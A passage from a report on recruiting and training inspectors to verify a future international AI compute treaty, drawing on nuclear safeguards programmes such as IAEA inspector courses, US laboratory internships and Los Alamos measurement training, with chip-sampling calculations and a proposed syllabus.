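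Mixing the two groups is difficult because, as Reed and colleagues report, students found the parts within their own discipline too easy and the parts outside it too hard. They recommend giving a mixed group a problem that no member can solve alone. For AI, a lawyer and a chip engineer could jointly decide whether a discrepancy in a data centre's inventory justified a request for managed access. The engineer would have to explain how strong the evidence was, and the lawyer would have to explain what the treaty allowed.

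### Growth, fellowships and teachers

The laboratories took 50 student interns in 2008, 110 in 2009 and between 50 and 100 a year from 2010 to 2012. In 2013 automatic cuts to the federal budget brought the number below 40. According to Gilligan and Milojevich (2014), in *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Next-Generation Safeguards Initiative*, staff at Oak Ridge proposed fourteen projects for interns the following year, and the initiative paid for four. About a third of all interns up to 2013 came from nuclear engineering, a tenth from international relations and another tenth from other kinds of engineering.

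From 2010 the initiative also offered graduate fellowships that paid tuition and a stipend for one to four years. Students had to write their thesis on a subject related to safeguards and spend summers at a laboratory. A university could take part only if it taught both the technical and the policy side. Eight laboratories hosted postdoctoral fellows. In 2011 the scheme opened to people with a master's degree, because laboratories were losing good interns at graduation.

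Short courses lasted between one and three weeks. Brookhaven National Laboratory ran a three-week general course, and Idaho National Laboratory ran a two-week course for people who hoped to become IAEA inspectors. The Los Alamos measurement course for serving inspectors is a separate and much older programme. Most of the short courses were introductory, and when the organisers surveyed participants, professionals repeatedly asked for more advanced mid-career training.

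One of the cheapest ways to find recruits was to look inside the laboratories. In autumn 2009 Los Alamos offered its own staff ten lectures on the nuclear fuel cycle. According to Reed and colleagues, 137 people from 30 divisions attended, and several had moved into safeguards work by the following spring. They already had technical experience and a job at the laboratory. An AI inspectorate could offer similar lectures to staff at government computing centres.

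The laboratories helped thirteen universities develop courses, and eleven planned to teach one for credit in 2013. At the University of Florida, for example, students wrote a dossier on a country's nuclear programme, learned how detectors work, modelled a fuel assembly on a computer and then spent a week at Oak Ridge. There they took measurements and played a game in which each team pursued its country's aims while the IAEA watched. The course was still an optional special topic, and because of timetable clashes it didn't fill all the places the initiative had paid for.

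A university course in safeguards usually depends on one interested professor. Lintereur, Goddard and colleagues explain in *Sandia National Laboratories Early Career University Faculty Mentoring Program in International Safeguards* that universities spend their travel and training money mostly on students, and research grants rarely pay for a professor to learn a new field. Sandia therefore paired two junior professors with its own experts and invited them for two weeks. One developed a graduate course on designing plants that are easy to inspect, with a tabletop exercise and four case studies. The other wrote teaching material on using drones and other robots for inspections. The programme reaches only two professors a year, but each may teach the subject for decades.

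### Did they stay?

The evidence that participants stayed in the field is encouraging but thin. Of the four policy interns at Livermore in 2008, three were working on safeguards a year later, and the fourth had joined a Pentagon programme to reduce weapons threats. A third of all interns came back for another internship, and more than 80% also took one of the short courses. In surveys, most participants said they were likely to pursue a career in safeguards. These measures show interest and early steps, but not the share of participants who were still in the field after five or ten years.

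The organisers knew about this gap and built a database of everyone who had taken part in a course or internship, partly to measure recruitment and retention. An AI programme should do this from its first day, when it has thirty people to track instead of several hundred.

The closest thing to a long-run figure comes from a broader scheme, the NNSA's graduate fellowship, which gives people a year's paid work, mostly in the agency's own offices. The *NNSA Graduate Fellowship Program Annual Report*, by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which helps to run the scheme, describes 65 fellows in the class of 2024–2025, chosen from 333 applicants. About 70% of them took jobs connected with national security, as did about 85% of more than 800 alumni when they left the fellowship. The next class had 72 fellows from more than 650 applicants. These are good results for a recruitment scheme, but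 "national security" here includes modernising warheads, and only some of the fellows worked on verification. The figures are therefore little help in estimating how many became inspectors.

*Beyond Human Capital Development (2014)*, a journal article from the Pacific Northwest laboratory, called placing entry-level staff on safeguards projects one of the initiative's more serious challenges. Budgets were tight. A project manager who needs results this year will choose an experienced person over a newcomer who needs supervision, even if every manager would prefer the laboratory as a whole to train newcomers. The article warned that leaving each laboratory to solve this problem alone could endanger the whole investment.

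Gallucci and Poe (2015), in *Safeguards Workforce Repatriation, Retention and Utilization*, found a similar problem among people with far more experience. They set out to learn whether Americans who had worked at the IAEA stayed in safeguards after coming home. In eleven telephone interviews, everyone said they had looked only for safeguards work, and most had found it easily. But many complained that they hardly ever got to do any. Gallucci and Poe then sent a questionnaire to 35 people, and 20 replied:

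- 90% had come home with valuable expertise, but slightly more than half felt that their employer did not value it or use it well.
- More than half spent less than one day a week on safeguards, and five of the twenty spent no time on it.
- 65% wanted to do more.

One former inspector joined a company that made verification equipment. She had used such equipment in the field, but the company gave her an administrative job. A junior officer wrote that colleagues in Vienna were putting off marrying, having children and buying a house while they waited for a long contract.

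Gallucci and Poe concluded that the safeguards workforce "may be oversaturated". Twenty replies are too few to establish that, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. However, a Los Alamos report from the same month is consistent with their conclusion. *Next Generation Safeguards Initiative Efforts at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Stevens and Hawkins Erpenbeck, 2015) describes four employees who had returned from the IAEA and received transition money to help them settle back in. Two of them used some of the money to look for project funding or write funding proposals.

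Within five years, the experts' diagnosis had gone from a coming shortage to a possible surplus. Both could be true, because a retirement creates a vacancy only if the post is still funded. The 2010 study counted how many people would leave, but the number of jobs depended on how much Congress and the NNSA chose to spend each year.

Starting an inspectorate from nothing makes this worse. In the earlier illustration, an inspectorate needed about 122 recruits to produce 50 qualified inspectors. If each inspector stays for seven years, about seven leave each year, and replacing them takes only about 17 recruits. University programmes large enough for the first intake would afterwards produce about seven times as many people as needed. It would be wiser to fill most of the first intake with experienced engineers on secondment, and to size the student programmes for the yearly replacements. Gallucci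 and Poe recommended that the NNSA work out how many junior, middle and senior staff its safeguards budget could support. An AI programme could publish its own figures before it advertises fellowships.

### The university centres today

The two universities in the 2008 pilots both had centres devoted to the subject. Texas A&M's Nuclear Security Science and Policy Institute linked engineering students with the laboratories. Gariazzo et al., writing from the institute, describe it as working at a time when the IAEA and the first Nuclear Security Summit, in 2010, were both calling for more trained people. The university also helped run a course in Britain that took participants inside the Sellafield nuclear site, a power station and an enrichment company's plant. Few academics could have arranged such visits without the support of a permanent centre.

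The future of the Monterey programme is less secure. In 2025 Middlebury College announced that it would wind down the institute's residential graduate programmes. The institute's James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which designed the policy pilot, could still offer short courses. But students and recent graduates of the institute had filled thirteen of the sixteen places in 2008, and many of them had worked at the centre as research assistants. Without the residential degree programmes, the centre would have to find students elsewhere and would have less time to get to know them.

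The NNSA also funds consortia of universities that work with the national laboratories. One of them, the Nuclear Science and Security Consortium, has a summer programme with Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NSSC-LANL Dr. G. Robert Keepin Nonproliferation Science Summer Program* (2024) describes an eight-week programme for 2025 in which students spent most of their time on a research project beside a member of staff. This design resembles that of the 2008 technical pilot. The Pacific Northwest laboratory has its own safeguards internship scheme, and Berkeley Lab describes a two-year postdoctoral programme that takes four fellows a year and introduces them to work across the laboratory system.

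Funding is still the main weakness. The initiative used to co-sponsor an annual summer course on nuclear policy at the University of California, San Diego. In July 2026 the course trained 32 people, chosen from nearly 150 applicants and split about equally between technical and policy backgrounds. IGCC (2026), the university institute that runs the course, reported that the NNSA had awarded money for it and then frozen the funds, and that a private donor, Longview Philanthropy, had provided support instead. The course has more than 550 alumni, including the director of Livermore. Even a programme with that record can lose its funding after the award and before teaching begins, so a new one in AI verification should have more than one source of income.

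### The IAEA traineeship

Almost everything described so far serves Americans. An international inspectorate needs staff from many countries, partly because states are more likely to trust a mixed team and partly because an inspector from a rival power may be unwelcome. But states with little nuclear industry have few places where a young engineer can learn the work.

The IAEA has run a safeguards traineeship since 1983. IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* offers up to nine places, starting on 1 February 2027 and lasting about eight months. IAEA's general web page, *Safeguards training*, gives ten months, but the 2027 description is the better guide to the next round. Governments nominate the candidates, who need good English and a degree in a relevant science or engineering subject. Two years of related work or advanced study is desirable. The IAEA prefers candidates from countries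 that are under-represented on its staff or have little nuclear activity, including those whose activity is expanding.

Trainees study reactor physics, radiation protection and the nuclear fuel cycle as well as safeguards procedures. Most of the programme takes place in Vienna, with some time in nuclear facilities elsewhere. The IAEA covers flights and health insurance, and pays a stipend of about €3,000 in the first month and €2,050 a month after that, or roughly €17,000 in all. It asks trainees not to bring their families.

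The traineeship does not guarantee a job. Graduates may apply for IAEA posts in open competition, and they and their governments must acknowledge this in writing. In 2001 the IAEA expected its inspectors to have six years' experience. If it still expects something similar, a trainee with two years would usually have to work elsewhere first. Many would presumably go home to work for their national nuclear authority, which is one of the programme's aims. This also helps the IAEA, because inspections go better when someone in the inspected country can prepare an accurate declaration.

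An AI treaty would need a traineeship for people from countries with little advanced computing. Advanced chips and large data centres are concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States and China. If an inspectorate hired only people with experience of such sites, most of its staff would come from the states it had to inspect. A traineeship could give network engineers and computer scientists from countries such as Kenya, Chile or Vietnam several months of work on large clusters. It would need cluster operators willing to host the trainees, and enough pay for people who might have to leave a family and a good job behind.

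### Research fellowships in AI verification

The existing AI programmes resemble the thesis end of the nuclear system. MATS, a research fellowship programme in AI safety, has a stream in its Winter 2027 cohort led by Mauricio Baker, whose study of verification layers appeared in the previous section. MATS's *Mauricio Baker* lists three possible projects on verifying treaties, alongside projects on other subjects:

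- Check that a model's weights are where the operator says they are in a cluster's memory, when the system software is trustworthy but the user is not.
- Work out in detail how a chip's power use depends on the fraction of its peak speed that it achieves. If inspectors knew this, a power meter would tell them more about how much computation a site had done.
- Find out whether a training program wastes a great deal of computation without affecting the result. A cheat could declare a wasteful run to account for all the chips' time, carry out an efficient version and use the time saved for something secret.

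An inspectorate would need answers to all three, and a fellow who worked on one would understand the evidence better than most recruits. But the fellowship trains researchers. Projects aim at a published paper, and fellows meet their mentor remotely for about an hour a week. A fellow can finish such a project without opening a server, reading a badly kept inventory or questioning a reluctant operator. The students at Los Alamos in 2008, by contrast, spent a week handling real material.

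The programme also lacks a way to ensure a broad range of nationalities. Its streams are in the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Washington. Foreign students may well take part, but the programme has no equivalent of the IAEA's preference for under-represented countries. For a treaty between the United States and China, the lack of a Chinese counterpart using shared material would be a serious weakness, because each side would train its people on its own assumptions about what counts as proof.

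Fellows also have no verification jobs to move into, because no inspectorate exists to hire them. They can go to research institutes, AI developers or government bodies that test models. The nuclear initiative had trouble placing people even though it had the IAEA, several national laboratories and a federal office as employers.

The table shows how AI programmes could borrow from the nuclear ones. The right-hand column lists proposals that nobody has tried.

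| Nuclear programme | Length and size | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Course for summer interns, with a practical week | About three months; 28 students in 2008 | Evening lectures for interns already working at data centres, then a week on a small test cluster |
| Policy and analysis course | One week; 30 students in 2009 | A mixed class evaluates an invented country from chip imports, satellite images and company reports |
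| Lectures for laboratory staff | Ten lectures; 137 people | The same for network, power and security engineers at public computing centres |
| Mentoring for professors | Two weeks; two people a year | Computer science lecturers join a mock inspection and write a course from it |
| IAEA traineeship | About eight months; up to nine people | Paid places for engineers from states with few large data centres |

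The option in the first row is probably the one to start with. It needs no new institution, because the interns already have a desk, a supervisor and a wage. A university would have to write the lectures and borrow a cluster for a week. The organisers should keep the groups small and test the students' knowledge beforehand, since a class that mixes chip designers with law students will otherwise draw the same complaints as in 2008.

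### Competing for the same people

Even a well-designed programme would have to compete with much richer employers for recruits. An inspector earns a fraction of what a senior engineer at a leading AI developer earns. AI engineers also have far better options in industry than safeguards engineers had.

Demand for people who can check AI companies is also growing without a treaty. Some independent evaluators now work inside AI companies. Under an accord of December 2026, AI companies are to hire outside auditors. These auditors will need many of the skills in the earlier worked example, such as reading training records, accounting for computation and confirming that a test took place as described. If audit firms recruit quickly, they could hire most of the people a future inspectorate would want.

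Audit firms could also solve the problem that troubled the nuclear initiative most by giving graduates of a verification course a job straight away, which would keep their skills in use while governments negotiated. An inspectorate could later hire people with several years' experience of real companies and records, which no fellowship can supply. The NNSA had nothing comparable in 2014. Private employers outside the field tended to treat time at the IAEA as an "exotic curiosity", in the words of one of Gallucci and Poe's respondents.

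Auditing a company differs from inspecting a state. The company chooses and pays the auditor, usually wants a clean report more than it wants to deceive, and cannot call on an intelligence service to help it cheat. A former auditor would still have to learn how to count chips under escort and how to work against a government that had spent years preparing a deception. Former auditors could also have a conflict of interest when inspecting a company that used to pay them.

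A government could reduce the competition by paying for training in return for service. It might fund a master's degree in computer engineering and a year with an audit firm, and the graduate would agree to spend three of the following ten years with an inspectorate if one were created. If there were no treaty, the graduate could serve the time with a national regulator instead. The offer would cost more than a summer course, but it would guarantee a public post, which the nuclear initiative could not.

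## Designing the introductory inspector course

The training that all IAEA inspectors receive begins with the Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards (ICAS). An AI inspectorate could copy much of it, including the changes the IAEA made after its inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

### What the IAEA teaches new inspectors

ICAS is for people the IAEA has already hired. The IAEA says about 250 people apply each year and it hires 15 to 25. Its job advertisement *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) requires a degree and at least five years' relevant experience, preferably in the nuclear field. Graduates in information analysis or international relations may apply if they specialised in a nuclear subject. In 2001, the IAEA also required a degree, but with six years' experience instead of five.

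The IAEA's introductory course for inspectors lasted ten weeks in 2001. By 2010 it took three months and had 13 recruits, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (2010). It now takes six months. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a yearly report to member states, describes ten modules and a class of 11 who finished in the year to June 2025. Another 11 started in March 2025. New inspectors spend a sixth of the advertised three-year contract on the course.

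The IAEA Bulletin article of 2001 gives the aim as bringing everyone to a common level of knowledge about the nuclear fuel cycle and the IAEA's responsibilities. Recruits study these subjects:

- The nuclear fuel cycle. Uranium passes from the mine through enrichment and fuel fabrication to the reactor, then to storage or reprocessing. Inspectors who know the route also know where someone could take material out.
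- The legal basis. Recruits learn what a state must report and where its agreement lets an inspector go.
- Material accountancy. Inspectors compare a plant's books with what the state has told the IAEA, then count the items and measure some of them.
- Seals and cameras. These show whether anyone has touched the material since the last visit. In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 verification visits but checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).
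- Measurement. Recruits learn to use radiation detectors and other instruments for nondestructive assay.
- Radiation protection. Inspectors must be able to work in a plant without harming themselves.

The accountancy relies on two numbers, which *The IAEA and its Safeguards System* (Zahradnik, 2011) explains in slides labelled as an ICAS module. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The detection time is how quickly the IAEA wants to notice that such an amount is missing. The limit is one month for fresh plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for material that would need much more processing. The significant quantity determines how small a loss inspectors must be able to find, and the detection time determines how often they must return. An AI treaty would need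 its own version of both, measured in chips and months of computing.

After the classroom course, recruits do a practice inspection at a working power reactor. They audit the records, check the fresh and spent fuel, examine the seals and cameras, and write everything up as they would after a real visit. The IAEA's *Training the Nuclear Watchdogs* (2006) describes the fuel checks. Inspectors count the fresh fuel assemblies and use a gamma-ray detector to confirm that they contain enriched uranium. They cannot handle the spent fuel, which lies under water in a pond, so they use a viewing device to look for the faint ultraviolet glow around each assembly. They also search the pond for places where someone could hide undeclared material.

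In 2010 the recruits also took written and oral tests. For one question, they had to identify which of several statements about the Additional Protocol were correct. The protocol, introduced in 1997, is an extra agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and access. A question like that can test knowledge of the law, but only the reactor exercise can test whether a recruit notices a missing fuel assembly. Recruits who pass go on their first real assignments with an experienced inspector and have a mentor for a year.

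All this depends on help from governments. The IAEA ran 78 staff courses in the year to June 2025, counting repeats, and held 34 of them outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities that member states lent. Data-centre operators might hesitate to do the same, because an hour on a large cluster is expensive.

### How many chips to check

A site may have far more items than a team can examine in a week, so recruits must learn to draw conclusions from a sample. They can use a standard formula to calculate how large the sample should be.

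Suppose a site has declared N chips, D of them are missing, and the inspectors check n positions at random. Each missing chip has a chance of about 1 − n/N of staying outside the sample. The chance that all D of them do so is about (1 − n/N)^D. The inspectorate decides what chance b of missing them all it can accept, sets the two equal and solves for n:

n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/D))

If 100 of 10,000 chips are missing and inspectors accept a 10% chance of finding none of the gaps, then b^(1/D) is 0.1^(0.01), or about 0.9772, and the sample is 10,000 × 0.0228, or 228 checks after rounding up. The formula slightly overstates the number, as an exact calculation gives 227. The table shows how the sample size changes with the number of missing chips and the detection probability, 1 − b.

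| Chips missing from 10,000 | Checks for a 90% detection probability | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 46 |
| 100 | 228 | 451 |
| 10 | 2,057 | 3,691 |
| 1 | 9,000 | 9,900 |

A site ten times larger needs about the same number of checks if the same proportion of chips is missing, though recruits tend to expect it to need ten times as many. The sample is about 230 whether 100 chips are missing from 10,000 or 1,000 from 100,000. Inspectors need a larger sample to detect a smaller missing proportion.

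The inspectorate therefore has to decide which losses matter. A hundred chips of the kind described at the start, each achieving 40% of 10^15 operations a second, would need about 80 years to perform 10^26 operations. But a state that took a hundred from each of fifty sites could do it with 5,000 chips in 19 months. The inspectorate should base D on an estimate of what the whole country could do with the missing chips, even though inspectors count chips one site at a time.

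The formula also depends on assumptions that a cheat would try to break. One is that the inspectors choose at random and the operator cannot move chips once the choice is known. Otherwise staff could carry a chip from a room already inspected to one the inspectors had not yet reached. Another is that inspectors always recognise an empty slot or a fake. If they recognise a good fake only half the time, they need twice as many checks, about 455.

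The formula also assumes that each check is a separate random choice. Suppose that each server holds eight chips and a cheat has removed 13 whole servers, or 104 chips. The 228 randomly chosen chips would sit in about 208 different servers, which take time to open. A tired team might instead open 29 servers and count all eight chips in each. That makes 232 chips, which seems to satisfy the formula, but the chance of finding a gap would fall from about 90% to about 26%. This would make a good classroom exercise because the shortcut seems reasonable.

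Even with a correct sample, the team learns only how likely it was to find at least one gap. Data centres regularly send broken chips away for repair, so one empty slot may have an innocent explanation, and the inspectorate needs a rule for when to investigate further.

Finally, N is the number of chips that the state has declared, so inspectors can't find an undeclared building by taking a larger sample.

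### What inspectors missed in Iraq

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, an Iraqi nuclear research centre, for years before the 1991 Gulf War, but learned only afterwards how little of it they had seen. The Washington Institute quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led the IAEA's team in Iraq, as saying that the centre turned out to be "very, very large" and that inspectors had previously visited only three or four buildings. Zahradnik includes two maps of the site. One marks the activities that Iraq had declared, at two reactors and a fuel laboratory. The other marks more than a dozen hidden activities, including several methods of enriching uranium, the production of uranium metal and calculations for a weapon. The IAEA appears to show recruits these maps early in the course, which is a good way to teach them how much inspectors can miss.

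Better training might have led inspectors to wonder about the other buildings, but it would not have given them the right to enter. They could inspect only the areas of declared sites where Iraq had declared work with certain nuclear materials. The IAEA later argued that Iraq could not have carried out most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had the powers of the Additional Protocol, and that the agency would have known more if it had been able to combine declarations with open sources and information from other states.

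The inspections after the war are a better test of what the inspectors knew, because the UN Security Council had given them the right to go anywhere in Iraq and question anyone. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, recalls that the IAEA had nobody on its staff who understood gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it, so almost all the centrifuge inspectors came from outside, as did all the knowledge of weapons. There was also no time to train anyone. Thorne, in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, describes how the IAEA had to send trained teams almost at once, with no budget for them.

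Kelley thinks habit was part of the problem. Material auditors were "not primed" to notice weapons work, and the IAEA's decades of experience had made it less curious. Kelley joined the inspections from Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, and as an outsider may be hard on the IAEA's staff. But he also has a later example from Libya, where in 2004 he and a French colleague found missile-factory furnaces that could also have melted uranium for a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards department soon dropped the factories from its inspection list because they handled no nuclear material. By then the department had spent almost ten years teaching inspectors to look beyond declared material. The decision may have had as much to do with the department's legal mandate as with habit, but in either case a new course had not been enough to prevent it.

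An AI inspectorate would make the equivalent mistake if it trained people so thoroughly in checking declared data centres that they stopped thinking about anything else.

### The courses added after 1991

The IAEA started to rewrite its curriculum in the mid-1990s, and *Enhanced training for strengthened safeguards*, one of its own papers from that time, describes some of the first new courses. By 2001 an inspector who had finished the basic training could begin with a week-long seminar on the new system and then take more specific courses:

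- Environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles that undeclared work has left behind. The course teaches them to plan where to wipe and to handle the samples properly. The results also need care. In South Africa a sample from an explosives test site contained highly enriched uranium, and Kelley reports that it had come from a workshop that also handled natural uranium.
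- Proliferation indicators. This course covers the equipment, materials and other signs that suggest secret nuclear work. A companion course deals with the misuse of research reactors.
- Observation. Inspectors practise noticing, remembering and interpreting what they see.
- Access under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors learn to prepare, carry out and report on short-notice visits. They may give as little as two hours' warning.
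- State evaluation. A four-day workshop teaches staff how to prepare the report on a whole country. Shorter courses teach them to search databases, use satellite images and protect confidential data.

The observation course is unusual because it has little to do with nuclear technology. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed it for the IAEA. According to *Recommended observational skills training for IAEA safeguards inspections. Final report*, the laboratory first looked at how other public and private inspection programmes taught observation skills, and concluded that their methods would need a lot of adapting. It also asked IAEA inspectors which skills mattered most in their work. *Basic visual observation skills training course. Final report* describes the resulting course, which IAEA inspectors first took in Vienna in February and May 1995. It lasts 16 hours, ideally spread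 over four days. Participants spend the first 12 hours on perception, attention, memory, mental mapping and judgement, and the last four on a simulated inspection.

Morris's *Training in Enhanced Observational Skills for International Safeguards Inspectors* adds that the course also tries to change inspectors' attitudes by encouraging them to be more inquisitive. The IAEA scheduled it together with the course on proliferation indicators, which taught inspectors what to look for. An inspector trained only in observation might remember every pipe in a room without knowing which one was suspicious.

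An AI inspectorate should test whether observation courses work, even though they sound sensible. It could send half of a class through a mock site before the course and the other half after it, then compare how many planted oddities each half reported. If its classes were as small as the IAEA's, it would have to combine several years of results.

Some of the new material later moved into the introductory course. Satellite images and short-notice access were separate advanced courses in 2001, but Zahradnik's slides for the introductory course cover both. This may be one reason ICAS has grown from ten weeks to six months. University-style courses have widened similarly. The 2023 course syllabus of ESARDA, a European association for safeguards research, has chapters on trade controls and open sources (Abbas, Krieger and colleagues, *Syllabus of ESARDA Course Nuclear Safeguards and Non-Proliferation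 Edition 2023*, 2023).

### An AI syllabus, week by week

The syllabus below is an illustration, and nobody has taught it. It is for recruits with some years of technical or investigative experience, and it covers only the shared training they would take before specialising.

| Week | Subject | Main exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The treaty, the inspectorate and past failures | Sort twenty requests to a host into those the treaty allows and those it doesn't |
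| 2 | AI chips | Identify boards by sight and label; find each one's speed and power draw in its data sheet |
| 3 | Data centres and site safety | Walk through a working site, draw it from memory and compare the drawing with the operator's plan |
| 4 | How training runs work | Train a small model and record the time, power and network traffic |
| 5 | Records of training and inference | Match ten sets of logs to the work that produced them |
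| 6 | Inventory and sampling | Calculate a sample size, then look for fakes among 500 boards |
| 7 | Seals and cameras | Review a month of footage and find the gaps |
| 8 | Interviewing | Question actors who play site staff, with and without an interpreter |
| 9 | Signs of undeclared sites | Decide which of thirty buildings could house a hidden cluster |
| 10 | Evaluating a country | Combine declarations, chip purchases and satellite images in one assessment |
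| 11 | Writing reports | Write a finding that another team can check without asking the author |
| 12 | Review | Written, oral and practical tests |
| 13–14 | Practice inspection at a data centre | Carry out every stage, from the first notice to the final report |

The order follows common practice in nuclear courses. VCDNP's *Safeguards for Policymakers* (2023), the programme of a one-week course in Vienna, starts with the fuel cycle and the history of safeguards, then moves on to the law and the inspectors' tools. Participants visit a nuclear power plant on the third day, when they know enough to ask useful questions. On the fourth day, they study cases of states that broke the rules.

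The IAEA taught inspectors to check declarations and only later to look beyond them. An AI course should teach both from the start. Week 1 should include the maps of Tuwaitha, and every practice site should contain something that its declaration leaves out, such as a locked room with its own cooling. The exercise staff should sometimes plant something odd but innocent, or recruits will learn to assume that everything strange is a violation.

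In week 4, recruits get a feel for how much computation training takes. A model with 100 million weights that trains on 2 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^18 operations, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. A chip capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that rate, should finish in 50 minutes. The recruits would predict the time, run the program and then explain why it took longer. It usually will, because small models often use a chip inefficiently. Recruits who have had to explain such a delay in their own work will be slower to accuse an operator because of a similar one.

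The nuclear inspections offer some good cases for teaching interviewing. Kelley noticed that senior managers of Libya's missile and nuclear programmes knew one another fairly well and plainly disliked each other. The missile managers thought the nuclear programme a waste of money, and some of the nuclear staff left the meetings. From this he learned something about how the two programmes were connected that no declaration had included. Language skills matter too. Nobody on the IAEA teams in South Africa could translate Afrikaans, so a Norwegian inspector worked out the gist of some government documents from their similarity to Norwegian. An inspectorate that has to read Chinese training records should have people who can read Chinese.

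Week 9 covers the power and cooling that a hidden site cannot easily do without. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would draw 14 megawatts and have to remove the same amount of heat. Recruits would look for a building with enough power and cooling and no obvious reason to need them. They would then try a harder exercise in which the state has divided the chips among twenty buildings. Each building would draw only 0.7 megawatts, as many ordinary businesses do, so recruits would have to rely more on purchase records and tips from informants.

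Tips can also waste a lot of time. In 1992 informants claimed that Iraq had made highly enriched uranium and buried it in graveyards. According to Kelley, the story conflicted with the technical evidence, since Iraq had never mastered the process and inspectors had already accounted for all the material it had imported. Digging up graves would have caused outrage for nothing. Another time, there were plausible rumours that a huge dam project near Mosul was cover for nuclear construction, so the team brought in an American dam expert, who found nothing suspicious. Instructors could present both stories without the endings and have the class decide what to do. Recruits would have to ask what else must be true if the tip is right, and whether anyone on the team is competent to check it.

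The IAEA's work in South Africa shows why the course needs a week on report writing. IAEA inspectors verified that the government had dismantled a small nuclear arsenal, something no inspectorate had done before, but they wrote summaries for policymakers and did not properly document the daily work. Kelley says that the IAEA lost the files on that work in the late 1990s and shredded some of them when they turned up again in 2008. The inspectors have all retired or died, so anyone who had to do a similar job would have little to learn from. In week 11, recruits should therefore exchange reports, and each should try to repeat part of another's inspection using only the written report. The report should keep what the inspector saw separate from what the inspector concluded.

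Data centres have high voltages, loud fans and gas systems for putting out fires, so AI inspectors should spend a day on safety before their first visit in week 3, though they don't need radiation protection. The IAEA has found that it needs more training in ordinary industrial safety and wants member states' help in developing a module on it.

### Principles or current products

A course could teach recruits about the chips and software that data centres use today, or about the principles behind them. The choice affects how soon inspectors become useful and how soon their knowledge goes out of date.

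A good argument for teaching specific products is that inspection is concrete work. Someone who understands parallel computing but cannot find the serial number on a board will hold up the whole team. The outside experts who looked for centrifuges in Iraq were effective partly because their knowledge was specific. Kelley writes that they were searching for the exact serial numbers of machines Iraq was known to have received. In Malaysia, by contrast, customs officers let centrifuge parts for Libya leave the country as ordinary machine parts because nobody had taught them what such parts looked like.

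A cheat can choose equipment that the course doesn't cover. New chips also appear so often that a recruit who memorised one generation might meet another within a year or two of qualifying. Principles last longer, because every chip uses electricity and gives off heat, and the sampling formula works the same way for any hardware. Kelley's main advice on choosing inspectors is to look for broad industrial experience, which helps people make sense of things they have never seen.

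However, some statements that sound like principles only describe current practice. "A large training run needs one large site" describes how developers have usually worked, and better methods of distributed training could make it false. The rule of six operations per weight and token fits a standard language model but not every possible design. Instructors should tell recruits which statements follow from physics or arithmetic and which describe current practice, and should review the second kind every year.

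A sensible compromise would be to spend roughly three-quarters of the course on principles and the rest on products, with the product lessons in separate units that instructors can replace. In the syllabus above, a new generation of chips would change most of week 2 and parts of weeks 3, 5 and 6. The lessons on law, interviewing and statistics could stay the same. Inspectors already in the field could take the new units without repeating the whole course.

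The exam in week 12 could test both kinds of knowledge. Recruits would first identify common boards quickly and from memory. Each would then receive a board the course had never mentioned, along with its data sheet, and have two hours to work out its speed, its power needs, how it connects to other chips and how an inspector could tell it from a fake.

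## Teaching measurement on real equipment

IAEA inspectors learn about measuring instruments in Vienna, but they learn to use many of them at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where they practise on real plutonium and uranium. The laboratory has trained nearly every new inspector since 1980. An AI inspectorate would have to train its inspectors on its own instruments in a similar way, although most of those instruments are still prototypes.

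### How Los Alamos came to train the inspectors

In the mid-1960s the physicist Robert Keepin spent two years at the IAEA and came back convinced that the agency would need to measure nuclear material on the spot. Until then, checking material usually meant sending a sample from the plant to a laboratory. In 1966 Keepin started a programme at Los Alamos to develop nondestructive assay, which measures material by its radiation or heat without altering it. By 1971 the laboratory had a battery-powered detector the size of a briefcase, which IAEA inspectors used for many years. Los Alamos also needed such instruments to track its own nuclear material (Summerscales, 2026, *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program*), so it had a reason to keep improving them whatever the IAEA wanted.

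The first course followed in 1973, and a course for IAEA inspectors in 1980. Since then the IAEA has required new inspectors to spend two weeks at Los Alamos within their first year. By 2023 the whole programme had run more than 400 courses for 7,000 people from over 50 countries. Only about one in seven was an IAEA inspector. The inspectors usually need just one introductory class a year, which would be too little work for the programme's 19 instructors. But almost anyone who pays the fee can take the general course, and it usually sells out within a day. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program* lists two five-day sessions of the general course in 2026, along with shorter courses on heat measurement and statistics.

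The laboratory's stock of material is hard to match. Rosenberg and Eaton (2016), in *Los Alamos*, list pure and impure plutonium, uranium at several levels of enrichment and a fresh fuel assembly. Inspectors train on some material that they should never find in a peaceful programme, so that they will recognise it if they do. The training building is also easy to enter, so classes run from 8:30 to 5:00 without hours of security checks each day.

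### From an unknown container to an answer

In an advanced class that Gibson (2026), in *Experts training experts*, describes, the instructor Pete Karpius handed trainees a small container and asked them to work out what was inside. It might or might not have held plutonium. A measurement of this kind usually goes as follows:

1. Check the detector. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies. The trainee measures a known source first and confirms that the detector reports the right energies.
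2. Measure the background. Walls, rocks and other samples in the building also give off radiation.
3. Measure the container. The detector sorts the gamma rays by energy and draws a graph, or spectrum, with a peak wherever many arrive. A peak at 414 kiloelectronvolts suggests plutonium-239, and one at 186 suggests uranium-235. Radium, which occurs in ordinary rock, has a peak at almost the same energy as uranium-235, so the trainee looks for other peaks before deciding.
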